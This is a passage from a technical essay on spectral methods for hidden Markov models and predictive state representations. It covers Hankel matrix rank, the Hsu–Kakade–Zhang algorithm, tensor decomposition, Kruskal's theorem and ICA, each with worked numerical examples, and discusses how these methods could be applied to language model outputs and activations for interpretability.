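Jaeger keeps this formula but lets the matrices have negative entries, as long as no sequence gets a negative probability. These models include every HMM and some processes that no HMM can match. His example is a "probability clock" that emits the letters a and b. Each a rotates part of a three-dimensional state by one radian, and each b resets it. As a run of a's gets longer, the probability of another a rises and falls between about 0.3 and 0.8 roughly every six steps. Three numbers are enough to track the clock exactly. An HMM with finitely many states can't track it exactly,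 because one radian is not a rational fraction of a full turn. Even a reasonable approximation takes at least six states. A search for discrete hidden states would therefore miss the simplest description of this process.

Littman, Sutton and Singh (2001), in *Predictive Representations of State*, extended the idea to systems that someone can act on. They represent a system's state as a list of predictions for "tests", which are short sequences of actions and observations. One example system has five positions in a row. The "float" action moves it one step left or right at random, and the "reset" action moves it to the right-hand end. The observation is always 0, except that a reset gives a 1 if the system is already at the right-hand end. After a reset followed by zero, one, two, three or four floats, another reset gives a 1 with probability 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.375 or 0.375, and with further floats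 the probability falls towards 0.2. No fixed window of recent events can reproduce these numbers, because the last reset may have happened any number of steps ago.

Littman and colleagues prove that a linear predictive state never needs more tests than the smallest hidden-state model has states. Each test's probabilities of success from the $n$ hidden states form a vector with $n$ entries. At most $n$ of these vectors can be linearly independent, and the prediction for any other test is a fixed weighted sum of the predictions for the independent ones. The float/reset system needs five tests with a linear predictive state, but only two if updates can be nonlinear. A neural network can update its state nonlinearly, so it may need fewer numbers than the linear theory suggests.

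### Why an HMM's Hankel matrix has low rank

Without actions, the same argument becomes a statement about a table. Give the table a row for every past $u$ and a column for every future $v$, and enter the probability of $u$ followed by $v$. This is the Hankel matrix $H$. For an HMM with $m$ hidden states, the operators split every entry into two factors:

$$H(u, v) = \left(\mathbf{1}^\top A_v\right)\left(A_u\,\pi\right),$$

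where $A_u$ is the product of the operators for the symbols in $u$, with the latest on the left. The factor $A_u\pi$ contains $m$ numbers and depends only on the past. The factor $\mathbf{1}^\top A_v$ also contains $m$ numbers and depends only on the future. Collecting the first kind as the rows of a matrix $R$ and the second as the columns of a matrix $S$ gives $H = RS$. Since $R$ has only $m$ columns, the rank of $H$ is at most $m$, however many pasts and futures the table includes.

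Each hidden state has its own row of probabilities, one for each future. The row for any past is a weighted sum of those $m$ rows, where the weight on a state is the probability that the past occurs and leaves the process in that state.

One can also go back from the table to the operators. *Neural Network Based Nonlinear Weighted Finite Automata* (2017) gives the recipe. Take a large enough finite part of the table, factor it as $RS$ with the smallest possible inner dimension, and let $H_x$ be the matching table with the symbol $x$ inserted between each past and each future. Then $R^+ H_x S^+$ is an operator for $x$, where the plus sign denotes the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that also exists for non-square matrices. (The paper multiplies row vectors from the left, so its operators are transposes of the ones here.)

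These results belong to the theory of weighted automata, which are like HMMs except that their weights can be any real numbers. *Feasability of Learning Weighted Automata on a Semiring* (2023) cites the central theorem, which Fliess published in 1974: a weighted automaton can compute a function on sequences exactly when the function's Hankel matrix has finite rank, and that rank is the smallest number of states the automaton can have. The rank can therefore be lower than the number of hidden states in any equivalent HMM, as it is for the probability clock, which has rank three.

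The full table is infinite, so in practice one chooses some pasts and some futures and works with the finite block they define. *Local Loss Optimization in Operator Models* (2012) calls the choice a basis if this block has the same rank as the full table. A poor choice can make the rank look too low, but never too high. *A Maximum Matching Algorithm for Basis Selection in Spectral Learning* (2017) proposes an algorithm for making the choice.

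### The algorithm of Hsu, Kakade and Zhang

Jaeger's earlier method learned operators by counting, but someone first had to choose a set of "characteristic events" whose probabilities separate the states. Choosing well takes some knowledge of how the hidden states relate to the symbols. Hsu and colleagues replaced this choice with a singular value decomposition, borrowing from a branch of control theory called subspace identification. Their proofs use only the first three symbols of many independent sequences. In practice, they recommend using the full sequences, and one long sequence can be enough.

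Given the number of hidden states $m$, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Estimate the probabilities of single symbols, pairs and triples by counting. The vector $P_1$ lists how likely each symbol is to come first. Each entry of the pair matrix $P_{2,1}$ is the joint probability of a first symbol (its column) and a second symbol (its row). For triples there is a separate matrix $P_{3,x,1}$ for each middle symbol $x$, with columns for the first symbol and rows for the third.
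2. Compute the singular value decomposition of the pair matrix $P_{2,1}$. Keep the left singular vectors that belong to the $m$ largest singular values, as the columns of a matrix $U$.
3. Compute a starting state, a normalising vector and one operator per symbol:
$$b_1 = U^\top P_1, \qquad b_\infty = (P_{2,1}^\top U)^+ P_1, \qquad B_x = (U^\top P_{3,x,1})(U^\top P_{2,1})^+ .$$
4. When symbol $x$ arrives, update the state:
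$$b_{t+1} = \frac{B_x b_t}{b_\infty^\top B_x b_t}.$$
The denominator is the probability that the model gave to $x$ before it arrived.

The pair matrix is a small corner of the Hankel matrix, with pasts and futures one symbol long (and with futures as rows). In terms of the unknown HMM, the pair and triple matrices are

$$P_{2,1} = O\,T\,\mathrm{diag}(\pi)\,O^\top, \qquad P_{3,x,1} = O\,A_x\,T\,\mathrm{diag}(\pi)\,O^\top .$$

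They differ only in the factor $A_x$. Multiplying by the pseudoinverse in step 3 cancels everything to the right of $A_x$, which leaves

$$B_x = (U^\top O)\,A_x\,(U^\top O)^{-1}.$$

The algorithm thus finds each operator in a different coordinate system, without estimating $T$ or $O$. Johnson (2012), in *Spectral Learning of Hidden Markov Model Predictive State Representations*, explains that it tracks predictions about the output, whereas the usual method tracks beliefs about the hidden state. The drawback, he notes, is that the learned model can't be used to answer questions about the hidden states, because it doesn't deal with them explicitly.

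Spectral learning doesn't start from random weights, so two researchers with the same counts get the same operators, apart from differences due to arbitrary signs and any ties between singular values. Different samples still give different counts, and the smaller the smallest relevant singular values are, the more data the method needs to reach a given accuracy.

### A worked example with two states

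Take an HMM with two hidden states and two symbols, c and d. Columns stand for the current state:

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad O = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.3 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first state usually emits c, the second usually emits d, and both tend to persist. In the long run the process spends two thirds of its time in the first state, so $\pi = (2/3, 1/3)$. The symbol c then has probability 0.6333, and the pair matrix is

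$$P_{2,1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4400 & 0.1933 \\ 0.1933 & 0.1733 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its singular values are about 0.542 and 0.072. Both are above zero, so the matrix has rank two and the process needs two dimensions. The pairs' only evidence for a second state is that their probabilities differ slightly from those of independent symbols. If successive symbols were independent, the pair "c, c" would have probability $0.6333^2 = 0.4011$ instead of 0.44, and the other three entries would also differ from the true ones by 0.0389.

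The theory allows any $U$ for which $U^\top O$ is invertible. With as many symbols as states, the identity matrix qualifies, and it makes the arithmetic easy to follow. The state $b$ is then simply the list of probabilities for the next symbol, and $b_\infty$ is $(1, 1)$. The triple matrix for the middle symbol c and the resulting operator are

$$P_{3,c,1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3160 & 0.1240 \\ 0.1240 & 0.0693 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B_c = P_{3,c,1} P_{2,1}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.792 & -0.168 \\ 0.208 & 0.168 \end{pmatrix}.$$

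The starting state is (0.633, 0.367). Seeing one c changes it to (0.695, 0.305), and a second c changes it to (0.718, 0.282). One could have read both of these off the pair and triple counts. Applying the operator once more gives

$$B_c \begin{pmatrix} 0.718 \\ 0.282 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.521 \\ 0.197 \end{pmatrix},$$

and dividing by the sum of the entries, 0.718, gives a probability of 0.726 that a fourth c follows three. The algorithm has never counted a sequence of four symbols. Someone who knew the HMM would have a belief state of (0.852, 0.148) after three c's and would calculate $0.8 \times 0.852 + 0.3 \times 0.148 = 0.726$, which is the same answer.

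The $-0.168$ in the operator can't be a probability, but it has a meaning. After any past, the probability that the next two symbols are both c equals 0.792 times the probability of c next, minus 0.168 times the probability of d next. A slightly larger piece of the Hankel matrix makes this visible:

| Past | Future c | Future d | Future c, c |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| c | 0.4400 | 0.1933 | 0.3160 |
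| d | 0.1933 | 0.1733 | 0.1240 |
| c, c | 0.3160 | 0.1240 | 0.2294 |

In every row, the last entry is $0.792$ times the first minus $0.168$ times the second. The three-by-three block has rank two. Anyone who knows the rank could calculate the bottom-right entry, the probability of four c's, from the other eight. In this way, the probabilities of short sequences can determine those of longer ones.

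### What the rank conditions exclude

Hsu and colleagues assume that every hidden state has a positive starting probability and that $T$ and $O$ both have rank $m$. They use all of these assumptions to show that the pair matrix has rank $m$. If one fails, the pairs may not reveal some part of the hidden state.

The condition on the starting distribution is the mildest. A state with zero starting probability may be missing from the counts of opening symbols. This problem does not arise if the process can get from any state to any other and has run long enough to reach its stationary distribution.

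The condition on $O$ rules out a state whose output distribution is a mixture of other states' output distributions. The three-state process described earlier, which emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, violates it. The state that emits the random bit has output probabilities of (0.5, 0.5), halfway between those of the other two states. The pair matrix has only two rows and two columns, so it can't have rank three, and the algorithm as given fails on this simple process.

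Longer windows solve the problem. Over two symbols, the state about to emit the fixed 0 always gives "0, 1". The state about to emit the fixed 1 gives "1, 0" or "1, 1", and the random-bit state gives "0, 0" or "1, 0". No mixture of two of these patterns produces the third, and the table of two-symbol pasts and two-symbol futures has rank three. Hsu and colleagues describe this modification and say their analysis carries over with few changes. However, longer windows require a larger table, since the number of possible windows multiplies with every added symbol.

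The condition on $T$ matters most for interpretability. Suppose a process draws its hidden state independently at every step, so that each state affects the current symbol but no later ones. All columns of $T$ are then identical, and the pair matrix has rank one however many hidden states there are. Longer windows don't help, because the past contains no information about the future. The method therefore can't find a latent variable that affects only the current token. Defenders can reply that such a variable is not part of the state, but a researcher might still want to know about it.

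The rank conditions also make an efficient algorithm possible. Learning HMMs in general is hard under cryptographic assumptions, but the conditions exclude the hard cases. Real data won't satisfy the conditions exactly. Hsu and colleagues show that their guarantee for the probabilities of sequences weakens only gradually if the data come from a process close to an HMM that does. However, the total error in the pair probabilities has to be far smaller than half the last relevant singular value, which in the example above is about 0.036. Venkatraman, Rhinehart and colleagues (2017) point out in *Predictive-State Decoders* that spectral methods lose their performance guarantees for larger departures.

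### A state space without preferred directions

Take any invertible matrix $S$ and replace the learned quantities as follows:

$$B_x \to S B_x S^{-1}, \qquad b_1 \to S b_1, \qquad b_\infty^\top \to b_\infty^\top S^{-1}.$$

Every $S^{-1}$ meets an $S$ when one multiplies the operators together, so all predictions stay the same. The same $S$ has to apply to every symbol's operator, but otherwise the choice is free. Jaeger proved that this is the only freedom left. Two models of the smallest possible dimension describe the same process exactly when an invertible linear map turns one into the other. (His version also requires the map to preserve the sum of a vector's entries, because his models always normalise by that sum.)

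In the example, the operator for c has these three versions, among infinitely many others:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 0.06 \\ 0.08 & 0.24 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0.792 & -0.168 \\ 0.208 & 0.168 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0.674 & -0.433 \\ -0.057 & 0.286 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first is $A_c$, which acts on the hidden-state probabilities. The second acts on next-symbol probabilities, and the third is what the algorithm returns when $U$ comes from the singular value decomposition. After three c's, the state is (0.852, 0.148) in the first coordinate system, (0.726, 0.274) in the second and (0.770, −0.095) in the third. The axes correspond to the hidden states only in the first system, and nothing in the algorithm distinguishes that system from the others.

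All three matrices have eigenvalues of about 0.730 and 0.230, since a similarity transformation leaves eigenvalues unchanged. During a long run of c's, the probability of another c approaches the larger eigenvalue. The change of coordinates also preserves other properties, such as the number of dimensions and whether two pasts lead to the same state, but it does not preserve lengths or angles. The method therefore recovers the shape formed by a process's belief states only up to stretching and shearing.

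The singular vectors depend on which pasts and futures are in the table and on how much weight each one gets, so they should not be treated as the missing features. Boots makes a similar point in *Spectral Approaches to Learning Predictive Representations* (2012), a thesis that extends the algorithm of Hsu and colleagues to systems with actions. He notes that even a randomly chosen $U$ will work with probability one, though learning will typically be slower.

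Researchers can also choose coordinates that are easy to read. Jaeger shows how to transform a model so that each coordinate is the probability of a chosen future event, as the next-symbol coordinates are in the example. For a language model, one coordinate might be the probability that the current sentence ends within five tokens. Such coordinates are easy to explain, but because the researcher chose them, they are not evidence that the network uses those axes. Recovering the hidden states themselves requires further assumptions. Hsu and colleagues sketch an extra step that recovers them using eigenvectors, though they consider eigenvectors generally unstable.

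Unlike an SAE, the predictive method produces a state space and rules for updating the state, but it does not determine which directions in that space are worth naming.

### Applying the method to a network's outputs

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a continuation gives the probability of the whole continuation. A researcher can therefore calculate entries of the model's Hankel matrix directly, without counting or sampling error. The researcher chooses a set of pasts and a set of futures, fills in the matrix, and computes its singular values. The operator for each token is then calculated using a similar matrix with that token inserted between each past and future.

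*Extracting Weighted Automata for Approximate Minimization in Language Modelling* (2021) treats the language model as a function on sequences and uses a spectral algorithm to turn that function's Hankel matrix into a weighted automaton. The automaton has explicit states and transitions, so it is far easier to analyse than the original network, provided it is a good approximation.

It usually makes sense to divide each row by the probability of its past, because otherwise common pasts dominate the table. This keeps the rank the same and turns each row into the list of continuation probabilities that Jaeger uses as the state. Columns for long or otherwise rare continuations still contain tiny probabilities, so they hardly affect the singular values. A direction that determines whether a model does something dangerous once in a million responses could easily fall below the cut-off. The extended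 logit matrix partly avoids this problem by using next-token scores, which are on a logarithmic scale. But low rank in the scores doesn't imply low rank in the probabilities, so Fliess's theorem doesn't apply directly to this matrix.

The output route can't show how the network is built. Two networks that give the same probabilities to all sequences have the same Hankel matrix, even if one is a transformer and the other a lookup table. If a network computes a variable that never affects its outputs, the variable doesn't affect the matrix either. For interpretability, the result is best seen as a specification of what the network must distinguish to produce its predictions. Finding where the network stores those distinctions requires examining its activations.

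### Applying the method to activations

If a network has to distinguish two pasts to predict well, its activations must differ somewhere, which is a good reason to expect predictive states in them. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) notes that predictive states give concrete predictions about the geometry of activations in networks trained to predict the next token. The simplest test is to compute the predictive state from a known process and check whether a linear map can read it from the residual stream. When the process is unknown, one can run the spectral method on the activations themselves.

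Activations are vectors of real numbers, so there is nothing to count. Averages of products take the place of the pair matrix. Boots gives the template in his treatment of Kalman filters, which track a continuous hidden state that moves linearly and has Gaussian noise. Choose a layer and subtract the average activation. At each token, stack the activations from the last $k$ tokens into one long vector $p_t$ (the past) and those from the next $k$ tokens into another, $f_t$ (the future). Let $\Sigma_{fp}$ be the average of $f_t p_t^\top$ and $\Sigma_{pp}$ the average of $p_t p_t^\top$. The best linear prediction of the future from the past is

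$$\hat f_t = \Sigma_{fp}\,\Sigma_{pp}^{-1}\,p_t .$$

If there are only $r$ hidden dimensions, $\Sigma_{fp}$ has rank at most $r$, for the same reason that an HMM's Hankel matrix has rank at most $m$. A singular value decomposition of $\Sigma_{fp}$ gives a matrix $U$ of $r$ directions, and the state is $s_t = U^\top \hat f_t$. Shifting the future window forward by one token and repeating the calculation gives the matrix that moves the state on by one step:

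$$\tilde A = \left(U^\top \Sigma_{f^+p}\right)\left(U^\top \Sigma_{fp}\right)^+ ,$$

where $f^+$ is the shifted future. This has the same form as the formula for $B_x$, and its result is also fixed only up to a similarity transformation.

Principal component analysis keeps directions with large variance, even when the variance comes from encoding the identity of the current token, which may matter little a few tokens later. Regression of the future on the past ignores such a direction unless it helps predict the future. It can also find a state that changes at every step, as long as the state changes predictably, whereas temporal SAEs reward features that change slowly.

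The length of the window matters. Boots illustrates this with 200 years of records of sunspots, which have a cycle of about 11 years. Each observation is one year of monthly figures. With one-year windows, the method captures only the variation within a year, and more data can't correct the state estimate. With 12-year windows, the two leading components resemble a sine and a cosine, which together track the position in the cycle. Text has dependencies much longer than any convenient window, although an activation can already contain information from much earlier in the text.

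This template fits a transformer only loosely. A Kalman filter's transition rules don't depend on what it observes, whereas an HMM has a separate operator for each symbol. How a language model's state changes surely also depends on the token. One can estimate a separate matrix for each token or group of tokens, but each is then estimated from less data. Boots also generalises the method to arbitrary features of the past and the future, so these need not be raw activations.

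A useful variation is to predict future tokens from present activations, which avoids using dimensions for internal details that never affect the output. Venkatraman and colleagues added a similar objective to the training of recurrent networks, which carry a single internal state from one step to the next. A simple decoder had to predict the next 2 to 10 observations from that state. Training often converged faster and reached better results on simulated control tasks, though some settings of the extra objective did worse than ordinary training. This is some evidence that ordinary training doesn't always produce a good predictive state.

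A recurrent network must carry all the information it will use later in its internal state, but a transformer can look back at earlier positions. The activation at one token has to support the prediction of the next token, while information for later tokens can stay at the positions where it first appeared. A regression on a single position could therefore miss part of the state, which is an argument for including several past positions in $p_t$.

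*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) argues that a transformer could carry out the spectral algorithm itself on the text in its context window. Attention layers can approximate the pair and triple statistics, and further layers can apply the operators one after another. The argument shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

A regression can fit well even if the network has learned nothing. Activations depend on the input tokens, and past tokens help predict future ones, so even a network with random weights will show some predictable structure. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) therefore compares trained transformers with an untrained one. It also requires proposed states to predict transitions in new data, and it intervenes on those states to check that the network's predictions change as expected.

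## The case for higher moments: tensor decomposition and independent components

Any invertible change of coordinates turns one predictive state into another that predicts equally well. If the process is an HMM, however, a second calculation on the triple counts that Hsu and colleagues already collect removes almost all of this freedom by recovering the hidden states themselves, in an arbitrary order. Independent component analysis removes a similar ambiguity for variables that add up linearly, also by using statistics beyond averages of products of pairs.

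### What pairs leave open

The two-state HMM from the earlier example emits c with probability 0.8 in its first state and 0.3 in its second. A simpler model, in which the hidden state is just the last visible symbol, also fits its pair counts. In the simpler model, c follows c with probability 0.695 and follows d with probability 0.527. The pair "c, c" has probability 0.44 under both models, and the other three pairs also have the same probabilities under both. The probabilities of triples differ. For example, three c's in a row have probability 0.316 under the original model and 0.306 under the simpler one.

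*Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2008) cites Joseph Kruskal's observation that a two-way table from a model with two or more hidden classes never has a unique decomposition. *A Method of Moments for Mixture Models and Hidden Markov Models* (Anandkumar, Hsu and Kakade, 2012) shows how a third observation helps. It treats the past, present and future symbols as three noisy views of the current hidden state, which are independent of one another given that state.

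For the example, tabulate the first and third symbols twice, once using only triples with c in the middle and once using all triples:

$$P_{3,c,1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3160 & 0.1240 \\ 0.1240 & 0.0693 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P_{3,1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4283 & 0.2050 \\ 0.2050 & 0.1617 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In terms of the unknown HMM, the first matrix is $(OT)\,\mathrm{diag}(O_c)\,T\,\mathrm{diag}(\pi)\,O^\top$. The second is the same without $\mathrm{diag}(O_c)$. Multiplying the first by the inverse of the second therefore gives

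$$P_{3,c,1}\,P_{3,1}^{-1} = (OT)\,\mathrm{diag}(O_c)\,(OT)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.943 & -0.429 \\ 0.214 & 0.157 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of this matrix, 0.8 and 0.3, are the probabilities that the two states emit c. Its eigenvectors are proportional to (0.75, 0.25) and (0.40, 0.60), the next-symbol probabilities given each current state. The operator $B_c$ from the predictive method has eigenvalues of 0.730 and 0.230 instead, because it combines emission with transition. In this matrix, dividing by $P_{3,1}$ cancels the transition.

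The rest of the model follows quickly. Fixing the middle symbol to d gives a matrix with the same eigenvectors and the eigenvalues 0.2 and 0.7, which completes $O$. Scaling each eigenvector so that its entries sum to one gives the columns of $OT$, and multiplying by the inverse of $O$ gives

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 1.4 & -0.6 \\ -0.4 & 1.6 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.40 \\ 0.25 & 0.60 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

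Only the order of the states is arbitrary.

If a model has more symbols than states, the method first uses singular vectors to reduce the tables to as many dimensions as there are states. If two states emit the chosen symbol equally often, their eigenvalues are equal and the eigenvectors are not unique. Anandkumar and colleagues avoid these ties by giving the middle symbols random weights instead of singling one out. They then reuse the eigenvectors with other sets of weights, which keeps the eigenvalues in a consistent order, and solve a linear system for the emission probabilities. The method also works when the observations are continuous vectors, and it then recovers the average observation in each hidden state, so applying it to activations would give one average activation per state.

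The rank conditions are the same as those of Hsu and colleagues. The extra assumption that the process has as many discrete hidden states as its rank determines the coordinates. Jaeger's probability clock has rank three but is not an HMM of any finite size, so any $T$ and $O$ recovered from it would have to contain entries that are not valid probabilities.

### From eigenvectors to tensors

The triple counts form a three-way table, or tensor. For an HMM with $r$ hidden states, each entry is a sum over the middle state:

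$$\Pr(x_1 = u,\, x_2 = v,\, x_3 = w) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} p_i\; a_i(u)\; b_i(v)\; c_i(w).$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of state $i$, and $a_i$, $b_i$ and $c_i$ list the probabilities of the past, present and future symbols given that state. Each term is a rank-one tensor (an outer product of three vectors), so finding the hidden states means splitting the table into such terms.

Anandkumar, Ge and colleagues (2012), in *Tensor Decompositions for Learning Latent Variable Models*, show that averages from Gaussian mixtures, topic models, HMMs and ICA can all take this form. Their simplest case is a collection of documents with one topic each. A document has topic $i$ with probability $p_i$, and its words are independent draws from that topic's distribution $\mu_i$. The probabilities of pairs and triples of words are then

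$$M_2 = \sum_i p_i\, \mu_i \otimes \mu_i, \qquad M_3 = \sum_i p_i\, \mu_i \otimes \mu_i \otimes \mu_i,$$

where $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the next.

The algorithm first finds a matrix $W$ for which $W^\top M_2 W$ is the identity. In the new coordinates, the vectors $v_i = \sqrt{p_i}\,W^\top \mu_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors. After this step, called whitening, the pairs give no further information, because a rotation leaves the identity matrix unchanged. The triples become $\sum_i p_i^{-1/2}\, v_i \otimes v_i \otimes v_i$, and rotating the coordinates does change them.

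To find the $v_i$, one repeatedly applies the tensor to a starting vector $\theta$ and rescales the result to length one:

$$\theta \;\to\; \sum_i \lambda_i\, (v_i^\top \theta)^2\, v_i, \qquad \lambda_i = p_i^{-1/2}.$$

The matrix version of this iteration has $v_i^\top\theta$ without the square. Suppose two directions have equal $\lambda_i$, and the starting vector has components 0.8 and 0.6 along them. The matrix version leaves this vector unchanged, since every direction in that plane is an eigenvector. The tensor version squares the ratio of the components at each step, so the ratio falls from 0.75 to 0.56, 0.32, 0.10 and 0.01. After four steps the vector points almost exactly along the first true direction. Anandkumar and colleagues prove that almost every starting point leads to one of the true directions. After finding one, the algorithm subtracts its term from the tensor and starts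 again.

An HMM needs an extra step because the three views have different vectors, which a linear transformation estimated from pairs of views maps to a common set. Whitening also makes the search tractable, since finding the best rank-one approximation to an arbitrary tensor is NP-hard. It only works if the $\mu_i$ are linearly independent, so there can be no more of them than there are dimensions.

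### Kruskal's condition

Uniqueness itself can extend further. The Kruskal rank of a set of vectors is the largest number $I$ for which every choice of $I$ vectors from the set is linearly independent. The uniqueness theorem for sparse dictionaries uses the same idea when it requires any $2s$ directions to be independent. Kruskal proved in the 1970s that a sum of $r$ rank-one terms has only one decomposition, up to order and scale, if the Kruskal ranks of its three sets of vectors satisfy

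$$I_1 + I_2 + I_3 \;\ge\; 2r + 2 .$$

The two-state example satisfies this with equality, since $2 + 2 + 2 = 6$. The smallest case with more terms than dimensions is five generic directions in four dimensions, where both sides equal 12. The theorem does not give an algorithm for finding the decomposition.

To apply the theorem to an HMM, Allman and colleagues group $2k+1$ consecutive symbols into the first $k$, the middle one and the last $k$, which are independent given the middle hidden state. They prove that with $r$ hidden states and $\kappa$ symbols, these groups generically determine the parameters up to the order of the states if

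$$\binom{k+\kappa-1}{\kappa-1} \ge r .$$

"Generically" means that the exceptions have total probability zero if one draws the parameters at random from a continuous distribution. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, three consecutive tokens are enough for up to 50,000 hidden states. With two symbols and three states, the theorem requires five consecutive symbols.

The parameters of real processes are not drawn at random, so it can be worth checking the condition directly. In five consecutive symbols from the process that emits a 0, a 1 and a random bit in turn, the first pair and the last pair each give Kruskal rank three. The middle symbol gives only rank two, because the random bit's distribution is a mixture of the other two states' distributions. The ranks sum to 8, the minimum the condition requires for three states. The five symbols therefore determine the hidden states of this process,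 even though its emission matrix fails the rank condition of Hsu and colleagues.

Activations are continuous, so a model whose observations are symbols from a finite set doesn't describe them. *Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov model* (2014) uses Kruskal's theorem to identify HMMs without assuming a particular form for each state's distribution of observations. These results all assume that the number of hidden states is known, and nobody knows that number for a language model.

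### Hidden states that look alike

Two hidden states can emit every symbol with the same probability and differ only in what comes later. For example, the next token in a program might have the same probabilities with two open brackets as with three. The Kruskal rank of the middle view is then one, so the three Kruskal ranks sum to at most $2r+1$, one less than the $2r+2$ that guarantees a unique decomposition.

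In *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*, Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026) study how much one can still recover. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is like an HMM in which an agent's actions affect the transitions and observations. Earlier tensor methods required full-rank transition and observation matrices for every action. Their method requires only that the Hankel matrix's rank equal the number of states and that some actions have invertible transitions.

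The method starts with an ordinary predictive-state model, which is correct up to an unknown similarity transformation. For each action, the operators for all observations sum to the transition matrix in the model's coordinates. Multiplying an operator by the inverse of this matrix cancels the transition and leaves what would be, in the true coordinates, a diagonal matrix of emission probabilities. The hidden-state axes are therefore the eigenvectors of a random weighted sum of these matrices, taken over all observations and all actions with invertible transition matrices. Because the sum pools these actions, two states can be told apart if their emission probabilities differ under any one of them.

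States that look the same under all of these actions share an eigenvalue, so the method can only return their combined probability. Shaw and colleagues prove that this limit is unavoidable by constructing two three-state systems that no sequence of actions can tell apart. In both systems, the second and third states look identical. One action taken in the second state leads back to the first with probability 0.5 in one system and 0.475 in the other, but small changes to the other transitions hide this difference.

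In simulations, the method recovered the observation probabilities, whereas expectation maximisation consistently settled on models that predicted future observations correctly but had the wrong matrices. Good predictions therefore don't show that a model has the right hidden states. Recovering the states also let the researchers tell a simulated agent to reach a particular hidden state, the middle of a hallway with ambiguous observations, without learning a new model. So far the method works only for systems with few states, because the Hankel matrix grows quickly.

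### Independent components

An HMM is in one hidden state at a time, whereas an activation seems to contain many features at once. ICA assumes that an observed vector $x$ is a sum of sources $s_i$ along fixed directions $a_i$:

$$x = \sum_i s_i\, a_i = A s,$$

where the sources are statistically independent. Subtracting the average and choosing the lengths of the $a_i$ gives every source mean zero and variance one. The covariance matrix of $x$ is then $\Sigma = AA^\top$. Multiplying $x$ by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ whitens the data:

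$$z = \Sigma^{-1/2} x = R s, \qquad RR^\top = \Sigma^{-1/2} A A^\top \Sigma^{-1/2} = I .$$

When there are as many sources as dimensions, $R$ is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Every such $R$ gives $z$ the same covariance, so the covariance can't determine $R$.

Fourth powers can. The excess kurtosis of a source is $\kappa_i = \mathbb{E}[s_i^4] - 3$, which is zero for a Gaussian. If $r_i$ is column $i$ of $R$, the excess kurtosis of the whitened data along a unit vector $u$ is

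$$\sum_i \kappa_i\, (r_i^\top u)^4 .$$

If two sources have the same $\kappa$, the formula gives $\kappa$ along either true direction but only $\kappa/2$ halfway between them, because a mixture of independent sources is closer to Gaussian than the sources themselves.

Rare features have high excess kurtosis. For an on/off feature active 1% of the time it is about 95, so ICA and SAEs can respond to some of the same structure. An on/off feature active about 21% of the time has an excess kurtosis of zero even though it is far from Gaussian, so a method that uses only kurtosis would miss it. Other measures of non-Gaussianity don't miss this particular case. For language models, Liu and Han use one based on the logarithm of the hyperbolic cosine.

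ICA's condition that at most one source may be Gaussian goes back to Pierre Comon's 1994 work. ICA can still identify a single Gaussian source, because once the other directions are known, the last one must be perpendicular to them in the whitened space. With two Gaussian sources, ICA cannot determine their individual directions within the plane they span, but it can still recover the non-Gaussian sources.

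FastICA, the usual algorithm, starts from a random unit vector $w$ and repeats

$$w \;\to\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[z\, g(w^\top z)\right] - \mathbb{E}\!\left[g'(w^\top z)\right] w,$$

rescaling $w$ to length one each time. The function $g$ depends on the chosen measure of non-Gaussianity. For kurtosis it is $g(y) = y^3$, and the right-hand side becomes $\sum_i \kappa_i (r_i^\top w)^3\, r_i$. This is the power iteration again, now for a fourth-order tensor. If two sources have equal kurtosis and the start has components 0.8 and 0.6 along them, the ratio of the components falls from 0.75 to 0.42, 0.075 and 0.0004 in three steps. To find all the components at once, a parallel version updates a full set of vectors and makes them perpendicular again after each step.

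Anandkumar and colleagues point out that if the ICA model holds, every local extremum of the kurtosis is a true source. Different random starts should therefore find the same set of directions, which an SAE's objective does not guarantee.

### More directions than dimensions

Theorists trying to learn the weights of a small neural network from data also had to choose between sparsity and higher moments. Sedghi and Anandkumar (2014), in *Provable Methods for Training Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, multiply the network's output by the gradient of the log density of its input. The average of this product is a matrix that determines the span of the first layer's weight vectors but not the vectors themselves, so they assume the weights are sparse. Janzamin, Sedghi and Anandkumar (2015), in *Beating the Perils of Non-Convexity*, use a third-order tensor instead, which can identify weight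 vectors that aren't perpendicular, even when there are more of them than input dimensions. Both methods require a continuous input with a known or estimated density, so they don't carry over directly to tokens.

For interpretability, it matters how many more directions than dimensions these methods can handle. Ordinary ICA finds at most 768 directions in the residual stream of Pythia-160M, one per dimension. *Kruskal's theorem* (2009) notes that if all three views have dimension $a$ and the directions are generic, Kruskal's condition holds up to $r = \tfrac{3}{2}a - 1$ directions. For 768 dimensions, that is 1,151, whereas public SAEs often have tens of thousands.

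Kruskal's theorem can guarantee uniqueness for at most 1,151 directions, but uniqueness may well extend beyond that. Rhodes (2009), in *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, stresses that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2021) proves uniqueness in some cases where the original condition fails. A symmetric tensor with side 768 has about 76 million distinct entries, and each direction adds 768 unknowns. Comparing these counts gives an upper limit of about 98,700 directions, but it doesn't prove that the decomposition is unique or provide an algorithm for finding it.

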